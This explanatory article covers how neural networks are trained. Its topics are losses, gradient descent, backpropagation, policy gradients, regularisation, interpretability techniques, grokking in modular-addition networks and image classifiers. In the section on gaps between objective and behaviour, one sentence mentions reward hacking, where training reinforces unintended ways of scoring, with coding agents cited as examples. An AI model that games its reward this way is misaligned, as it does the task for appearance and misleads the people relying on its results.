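# Training objectives in neural networks: how systems are told what to optimise and what solutions they find

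## What a training objective is and how training follows it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its designers choose a training objective, a number that measures how well the network does on a body of data. An automatic procedure called training then changes the parameters to lower this number if it is a loss, or raise it if it is a reward. In conventional software, by contrast, programmers write out the steps that lead from an input to an output. Networks trained this way recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins, translate between languages and write computer programs. The idea of assigning a numerical penalty to a wrong answer goes back to Laplace, and Abraham Wald brought it back into statistics in the middle of the 20th century.

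Designers write down the objective in full, but training finds the learned solution, which is the procedure the trained network uses to get from input to output. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Designers therefore cannot tell from a low loss how the network reaches its answers, or whether it shows the intended behaviour, meaning what they want from it, including in situations that the training data do not cover.

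### A function with parameters

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes a network that tells cats from dogs in colour photographs of 100 by 100 pixels. Each photograph consists of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network maps these numbers to a label, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. This map is written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the network's parameters. Changing θ changes the map. Fitting a straight line to points on a graph works on the same principle, but a line has two parameters and a large network has billions.

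Most networks compute f in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and the activations for a given input make up the network's representation of that input. Without the nonlinear function, two layers could be replaced by one, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything new. Hanada illustrates the limits of a single layer with exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the input pairs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, so one layer with a threshold cannot compute the function, though two layers can.

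### Where the usual losses come from

Many common losses come from maximum likelihood, the statistical principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the chance of heads is 0.5, the probability of exactly that count is about 0.001. If the chance is 0.85, the probability is about 0.24. No other value gives a higher probability, so 0.85 is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Hanada adds that no theorem makes this the right criterion, and that people use it because it seems natural to them.

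For predicting quantities, the standard loss is squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))²

Here yₖ is the correct answer for example k, and n is the number of examples. The formula follows from maximum likelihood if the measured answers scatter around the prediction in a Gaussian bell curve of width σ. The probability density of yₖ is then proportional to exp(−(yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))² / 2σ²). The density of the whole data set is the product of these terms, and the logarithm of the product is a constant minus the sum of the squared errors divided by 2σ². The parameters that make the data most probable are therefore the ones that minimise the sum of squared errors. The value of σ does not affect which parameters are best, as long as every example shares it.

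For choosing among classes, the network first computes a score sⱼ for each class j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Every pⱼ is positive and together they add up to 1. The probability of the whole data set is now the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct classes. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and averaging gives the cross-entropy loss:

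L(θ) = −(1/n) Σₖ log p(yₖ | xₖ; θ)

Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, notes that this loss is also called negative log-likelihood. The loss on an example is 0 if the network gave the correct answer probability 1, 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at probability 0.01, so confident errors produce large losses. Hanada also proves that the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, which matters for any system whose outputs people read as probabilities. If seven in ten photographs of a certain blurry kind show dogs, the best output for such a photograph is 0.7 for "dog", and a network that answers with certainty has a higher average loss.

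The choice of loss can change the answer even when the data and the model stay the same. If the observations are 0, 0 and 10, and the model predicts a single number g for all three, the total squared error is 2g² + (10 − g)². Its slope, 6g − 20, is zero at g ≈ 3.33, which is the mean. The total absolute error for any g between 0 and 10 is 2g + (10 − g) = 10 + g, which is smallest at g = 0, the median. The right loss depends on the purpose of the prediction. A planner who has to budget for the total over many days needs 3.33, while someone who wants to be exactly right as often as possible needs 0.

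### Following the slope

Gradient descent is the usual way to lower a loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each step moves every parameter a little against its slope:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Hanada compares the procedure to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

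One step can be worked by hand. Suppose a network has given three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the second class is correct. Softmax gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is −log 0.245 = 1.41. For simplicity, we can treat the scores as the parameters. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is then the probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for the others, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes as "prediction minus label". A step of size 1 gives the following:

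| Class | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The new loss is −log 0.551, or about 0.60. If the slope had stayed constant, the loss would have fallen by 1.02, the squared length of the gradient. It fell by 0.81 because the slope flattens as the correct class gains probability. For a step of size 0.1, a constant slope would give a fall of 0.102, and the actual fall is 0.100. Gradient descent works with small steps because these two values are so close.

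The same example shows why designers rarely train on the number of wrong answers, the quantity they care about most. Class 1 has the highest score before the step, so the network's answer is wrong. Any step shorter than about 0.70 leaves class 1 with the highest score, so the error count does not change, although the cross-entropy falls steadily. Cho points out that the error count is flat almost everywhere as a function of the parameters, so its slope gives no direction in which to move. Training therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one designers want, and cross-entropy is the usual choice. Even for a plain image classifier, then, what training lowers differs slightly from what its designers want.

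Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. It stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may be at a local minimum, lower than its surroundings but not the lowest point overall. Hanada trained a network with nine parameters on the four input pairs of exclusive-or, starting from random parameters and taking 100,000 steps. About one run in three or four gave a good result, though only the starting parameters differed between runs. Data sets are often too large to go through at every step, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds another source of chance. This takes much less computation, and the noise can help because a local minimum that depends on a few particular examples disappears whenever those examples are absent from the batch.

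### Backpropagation

In a real network the scores are not parameters. They depend on weights in many layers, and training needs the slope for every weight. The crude method is to nudge one weight, run the network again and see how the loss changes, which takes a separate run for each of perhaps billions of weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, set out the steps. The forward pass computes and stores every activation and then the loss. The backward pass starts at the output with an error term δⱼ for each unit j, the slope of the loss with respect to that unit's weighted sum. The slope for the weight wⱼₖ, which leads from unit k to unit j in the next layer, is

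∂L/∂wⱼₖ = δⱼ × aₖ

where aₖ is the activation of unit k. The error term of unit k itself comes from the layer above it:

δₖ = (Σⱼ wⱼₖ δⱼ) × (slope of the bend at unit k)

In the example with three classes, the output errors are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Suppose that a ReLU unit in the layer below has activation 2 and feeds the three scores with weights 0.5, 1 and −1. The slope of the loss for its weight to the correct class is −0.755 × 2 = −1.51, so gradient descent raises that weight. The unit's error term is 0.5 × 0.665 − 0.755 − 0.090 = −0.51, multiplied by the ReLU's slope, which is 1 because the unit's input is positive. The negative sign means that a larger activation would lower the loss. The same arithmetic then passes this error to the next layer down.

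Standard software now does all of this automatically. Cho remarks that anyone who picks a loss with usable slopes can take the gradient for granted, so designers now put their effort into choosing the loss and the data instead.

### Scores without a slope

Some goals give a score but no slope. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a reader prefers one reply to another. Neither verdict comes as a formula in the network's parameters. Reinforcement learning gets round this by sampling. The network defines a probability p(y; θ) for each possible output y. The objective is the average reward over outputs drawn from the network:

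J(θ) = E[R(y)]

Its gradient, the policy gradient, is

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇ log p(y; θ)]

Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, the slope of the sum Σ R(y) p(y; θ) is the average of R(y) ∇ log p(y; θ) over sampled outputs. Training therefore draws an output, obtains its score, and shifts the parameters to make that output more probable, in proportion to the score. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace this rule to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that because the reward is only a multiplier, any type of reward function will work, even one without a slope. For a sequence of actions, the log-probabilities of the separate actions add up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the terms for the environment's own behaviour drop out of the slope because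 they do not depend on θ, so training needs no mathematical model of the environment.

This generality has a drawback, which the three-class example shows if the network samples a class and receives a reward of 1 for class 2 and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.245. Its gradient with respect to the scores is (−0.163, 0.185, −0.022), which is the direction that gradient descent on the cross-entropy would take, multiplied by 0.245, the probability of success. If the network found the right answer once in a thousand attempts, the gradient would be a thousand times smaller than with a labelled example, and if it never did, the gradient would be zero. Davis and Recht point out that a language model must already succeed sometimes before it can improve by training on its own correct answers. Gradient estimates from samples are also noisy. About three in four samples in the example earn no reward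 and so produce no update, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names high variance as the main practical weakness of the simplest version of this method.

Engineering details can also change the objective. Davis and Recht analyse several popular algorithms for training on answers marked either right or wrong. Plain REINFORCE raises the average probability of a correct answer. Sampling several answers and training only on the correct ones comes close to raising the average logarithm of that probability, which gives more weight to questions the model seldom gets right. GRPO, a widely used method that rescales rewards within a group of sampled answers, comes close to raising the average arcsine of the square root of that probability. All three would produce the same result in a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, but might produce different results in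 a model that must do worse on some questions to do better on others. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one scaling to another.

### New data and regularisation

A network can reach a low loss by storing its training examples, but this is of little use on new ones. Developers care about generalisation, the network's performance on examples not used in training, so they set some of the data aside to measure it. Bandeira and colleagues describe a common split of 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation (comparing different designs and settings) and 20 per cent for a final test. For very large data sets, a split of 98, 1 and 1 per cent is not unusual. They advise running the test exactly once. A developer who adjusts the design after seeing the test score and then tests again has begun to fit the test set, and the score is no longer a reliable estimate of generalisation.

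Regularisation means measures that favour solutions likely to carry over to new data. Some of them change the objective directly. A weight penalty adds λ‖W‖², the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ, to the loss, so large weights are worth keeping only if they reduce the error enough to offset the penalty. For the observations 0, 0 and 10, adding λg² to the mean squared error moves the best guess from 3.33 to 3.33/(1 + λ), or 1.67 when λ is 1. Other measures leave the formula unchanged. Dropout switches off random units during training, early stopping ends training when the validation score no longer improves, and data augmentation adds shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of the training images. Stochastic gradient descent, with batches that are not too large, also makes a network less likely to fit accidental patterns. The learned solution therefore depends on the whole training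 procedure as well as on the loss. The effect can be large, as when a small network trained on modular addition jumps to near-perfect performance on new examples long after it has fitted the training set, a phenomenon known as grokking.

### Tokens and attention

Networks that handle text read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different places in the text. It computes three new vectors from the vector at each position, a query, a key and a value, using weights learned in training. To update position i, it scores every available position j by multiplying the query at i with the key at j, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output at i is the average of the values under those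 weights. In "the cup fell off the table because it was wobbly", a large weight from "it" to "table" would carry information about the table to the pronoun's position. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads. A transformer is a network that alternates attention with the ordinary layers described above, known as feed-forward or MLP layers. Because every position may draw on every other, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. When the task is to continue a text, a final softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the token that actually came next.

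### Ways of studying a learned solution

Researchers can inspect every activation in a network, but they can't understand the network just by reading a list of a million numbers. The cases that follow rely heavily on three techniques, which are probes, ablation and activation patching.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers use probes on language models, where the property is usually linguistic, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, an animal classifier's activations might encode the brightness of each photograph even if its answers never depend on brightness. Barez and colleagues say the first wave of such studies, between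 2016 and 2019, produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they warn that drawing conclusions from presence alone requires careful thought.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by overwriting the component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a data set, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better grounded, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. With either method, ablating a component that any of these facts depends on may spoil the answer, so a wrong answer does not show which fact was disrupted.

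Heimersheim and Nanda describe activation patching with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. The researcher then measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones handle the landmark. The language of the prompt and the type of question are the same in both runs, so patching components that deal only with those does not move the answer.

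The method also works outside language. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. While the network processed a recording of rain, they inserted the output that the feed-forward module in the first block had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the corresponding module in either of the next two blocks also changed the answer, but patching any later one did not. The experiment shows that these early modules carry the difference between the two recordings. It doesn't show what they compute from that difference, and a single pair of recordings is little evidence about other sounds.

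Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which component C is active only if both A and B are. Restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, but spoiling A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough and spoiling A alone does no harm. Researchers have found this second arrangement in real models, where backup attention heads take over when the main one fails. In one study the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A component can therefore look unimportant under ablation even though it produces most of the effect in normal operation.

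Most experiments patch one place at a time and then combine the results into an account of a whole mechanism, which can also miss interactions between places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested this on three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction between two places was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both at once as when they patched each one alone. An explanation built from single patches therefore deserves less confidence than one whose parts have also been tested together.

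### Three gaps between objective and behaviour

There are three reasons a trained network may not behave as intended. They need different remedies, and the cases in the following sections combine them in different proportions.

The objective may not match what the designers intend. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know the sales of a typical day, and the analyst minimises squared error. Sales figures of 0, 0 and 10 then give the answer 3.33, which matches none of the days. Better optimisation and more data of the same kind would only give that wrong answer more precisely, so the analyst needs a different objective. The gap between objective and intention can become wide when a system is trained with rewards, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including ways of scoring that the designers never had in mind. This is called reward hacking, and coding agents provide the clearest examples.

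Several solutions may fit the training data equally well. Suppose that a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that the two inputs are equal in every training example, and that the correct answer is their common value. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have zero loss, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 they give 1, 0 and 0.5. The objective does not distinguish between these solutions, so other parts of the training procedure determine which one the network learns. Gradient descent from zero arrives at (0.5, 0.5) because both weights receive the same update at every step, and a small weight penalty favours the same pair. In Hanada's example, several of the dogs in a set of photographs are huskies in snow, and a network may learn to treat snow as a sign of a dog. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations that matter.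 Image classifiers provide many examples. Adding photographs of dogs on grass and of snow without dogs helps, while adding more huskies in snow does not.

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. A low loss is evidence only about performance on that distribution, and the inputs a system meets in use may differ. Hanada once noticed that automatic subtitles worked badly for her own Japanese accent but well for a colleague's Indian accent, and suspected that the training recordings were unbalanced. Even if the objective is sound and the data determine the right answer for every voice they contain, the system may fail on a voice they lack. A change in inputs also exposes shortcuts. The three pairs of weights agree on every input with x₁ = x₂, and a network that relies on snow looks faultless until someone shows it a dog on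 a beach. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal either failure, because it usually comes from the same collection as the training data.

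## Modular addition: a small network whose solution has been read from its weights

Modular addition is addition that wraps round. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1, the remainder after dividing 13 by 12. In the best-known version of the task, both numbers run from 0 to 112 and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by the prime number 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so it can learn how the numbers are related only from the sums in which they occur. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough for researchers to test a trained network on all of them.

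Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The objective was the cross-entropy on the correct answer among 113 candidates. A network that gives every candidate the same probability has a loss of log 113, or 4.73. The researchers also used weight decay, which works much like a penalty on squared weights. With their settings, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight halves in about 700 steps unless the cross-entropy gradient counteracts the decay.

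### Grokking

The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 steps, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking*. Their most extreme example was division modulo 97, with half of all pairs in the training set. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and test accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

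The delay is long when training data are scarce. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of all pairs in the training set. When the share was around 25 to 30 per cent, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. On some tasks, networks memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within the step limit. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this happened even when they were trained on up to 95 per cent of the pairs.

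### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It places the numbers round a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Here P is 113, and k is a whole number, the frequency, that sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The network's first layer turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the pairs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

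cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point at angle w(a + b). A full turn leads back to the same point, so the wrapping needs no extra step. The output layer compares this point with the position of every candidate answer c and adds up the results for several frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

Each αₖ is a positive weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo P.

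Take P = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. The angles are 257.1° and 205.7°, with cosines −0.223 and −0.901 and sines −0.975 and −0.434. The identities give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975 for the sum, which is the point at 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The candidates score as follows:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

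The network answers 2, which is the remainder after dividing 9 by 7.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but with P = 113 the runner-up would score 0.9985 against 1 for the correct answer. The network's weights would have to magnify the scores about 10,000 times to reach the test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ that it achieved. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer may lie close to the right one on one circle, but not on all five. If all five frequencies carry equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, so magnifying the scores about seven times is enough to reach the same loss.

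Several checks support this reading. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, 433 closely follow a formula in a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. The weights from this layer to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those patterns from the layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving every candidate the same probability. Keeping only those patterns halved the loss. In a separate ablation on the output scores, deleting any one of the frequencies seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The ablations show that the network depends on these waves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

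The analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network, but larger models can contain related mechanisms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a group of 28 feed-forward units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses these units both for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

### A low loss does not fix the solution

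Early in training, the same network had fitted the same pairs without a general rule. Experiments with image classifiers had already shown how easily this can happen. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network called Inception on a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one, leaving no relation between photographs and labels to learn, and trained it again. Both runs used the same network, training settings and form of loss, with no weight decay or data augmentation.

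| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on the test. On a larger collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can fit the correct labels for its training photographs while also fitting wrong labels for other photographs. Some parameter settings are therefore perfect on the training set and useless elsewhere, and a low training loss does not rule them out. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each.

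The experiment leaves open why training on the true labels led to a network that did well on new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the classical answer fails because the network generalised well even though the range of functions it could represent was not simple. Adding weight decay to the run with true labels raised test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent, so explicit regularisation is not the answer either. Something else in the training procedure must favour some of the solutions that fit the training data. In modular addition, researchers can watch one solution replace another within a single run.

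### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the loss when they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output, and the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the training answers depended increasingly on the key frequencies. The rotation procedure was largely in place before test accuracy jumped. The jump came in a third phase, up to step 14,000, when the remains of the memorised answers, which had been interfering, disappeared.

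Training continues to change a network with perfect training accuracy because the cross-entropy is still above zero. If the correct answer leads each of the 112 others by 10 points, the loss is about 0.005. With a lead of 20, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the lead, which takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this balance favours whichever procedure gets the larger lead from a given amount of weight. Memorising takes more weight with every added example, while the general rule takes the same amount regardless. Above some critical size of training set, the rule needs less weight than memorising, and if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, the result is grokking.

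Varma and colleagues then tested predictions from this account. They trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and found that larger training sets did require larger weights for the same lead. Networks that used the trigonometric rule showed no such trend. Next they took a network that had generalised perfectly and continued training it on a small subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect that size. They called this ungrokking. The result is strong evidence for the account, because the network already had the rule, the rule was right for every remaining example, and training still replaced it with memorised answers. In a last test, they used training sets just above the estimated critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended at middling test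 accuracy.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the competition between frequencies to the random starting weights. Each unit starts with a mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. When data is scarce, the other frequencies survive for a while and help to fit individual examples, until weight decay removes them. In the paper's experiments, even the memorising network could answer 8 + 3 if 3 + 8 was in its training set, but it failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order.

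Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in their division example. Varma and colleagues accept that this leaves their account incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions, though more weakly. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their own networks without some form of regularisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

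Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, instead attribute the delay in generalisation to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network that starts with very large weights fits its examples quickly and generalises only after the weights have shrunk. Using this explanation, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, which counts against any explanation that depends on features unique to neural networks. They suggest that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

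These accounts are compatible in outline. A model first fits its data, then drifts among solutions that also fit, towards ones that are simpler by some measure. Weight size is only one such measure. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) points to experiments in which penalties that favour sparse weights (mostly zeros) also led to delayed generalisation. Where weight decay drives the change, the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to its strength, so halving it roughly doubles the delay.

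### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also get every answer right with a procedure other than rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention multiplied cosines and sines as described above, which they named the Clock. The network with constant attention used a different procedure, the Pizza, which begins by averaging the two points.

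The midpoint between the points for a and b lies at half the angle w(a + b), or directly opposite. The next layer doubles that angle, using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score has an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is a weakness because when the two points are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint lies near the centre and its direction is hard to read. With P = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for the pair 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for the pair 3 and 0. At frequency 2 the factor for 3 and 0 is 0.90, so a second circle can make up for the first where it is weak. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent; with three, it was 91.4 per cent. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of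 the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. Stronger attention led to the Clock and weaker attention to the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was about 6 to 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained. All of them give the right answer to every possible question, so neither the training loss nor any test of accuracy on this task would distinguish them.

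### One description or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute how different these solutions are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they propose a single description of both, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine its remainder after division by 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10. Each of the first two leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates for the third, and the two sets have one member in common. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a unit tuned to one frequency responds to a band of candidates around the right answer on its own circle. The bands for several frequencies overlap only at the right answer.

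The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock, Pizza and plain feed-forward networks. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by 0.4 before any magnification. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers, which learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their description leaves out how a network computes its waves, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ, so it does not by itself refute Zhong and colleagues.

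Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the ReLU units in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity, and the researchers concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". This weakens the claim that attention does the multiplying, but not the finding that the feed-forward layer's output contains the cosine and sine of w(a + b), because both procedures produce these by that stage.

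How the network receives the two numbers still matters. Networks that received the numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus, a ring-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it. This may explain why *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), which also gave its networks the numbers side by side, found trigonometric addition but no match with the Pizza.

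Sager and colleagues changed only how training distributes its updates. Under standard training, weight decay outweighed the small gradients of some units and made them inactive, leaving the equivalent of about 154 of 256 units active. When the researchers gave every unit's gradient the same size, about 254 stayed active. The training loss was nearly the same and the networks still used a trigonometric procedure, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The networks with more active units were more robust to random deletion of units. Those with fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they had idle units available for the new task.

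## Image classification: learning to recognise objects from labels

Unlike modular addition, telling a cat from a fox in a photograph has no known short rule, so designers of image classifiers rely on examples that people have labelled. The best-known collection is ImageNet. Most research uses a version with more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The training objective is the average cross-entropy on those labels. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of log 1,000, or 6.91.

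A label names the object in a photograph but not the features that identify it, so the loss does not discourage shortcuts such as recognising a boat by the water around it.

The loss also does not reflect how bad a mistake is. If the label is "tabby cat" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20 whether the other 0.7 goes to another kind of cat or to a truck. Designers who care about the difference have to add it to the objective, for instance by penalising some errors more.

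The loss is calculated only on photographs of objects from the 1,000 classes. Softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1 over those classes, so the network assigns any other object to one or more of them, and nothing in training discourages it from doing so confidently.

### From edges to object parts

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. The network uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect an edge in the corner of a picture in the same way as an edge in the middle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the units and weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They found units that detect edges and curves in its early layers, and floppy ears, wheels and dog heads in later ones.

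Their most thoroughly examined case is a family of units called curve detectors. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. The layer below contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each later one. When two connected detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The weighted sum is therefore large when pieces of curve line up along the arc. When the detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

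As a simplified example, suppose five weights along the arc equal 1 for the matching orientation and −1 for the opposite one. A complete curve then gives a sum of 5, and a curve that breaks off after three pieces gives 3. A curve that bends the other way gives −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A detector for another orientation has the same weight pattern, rotated.

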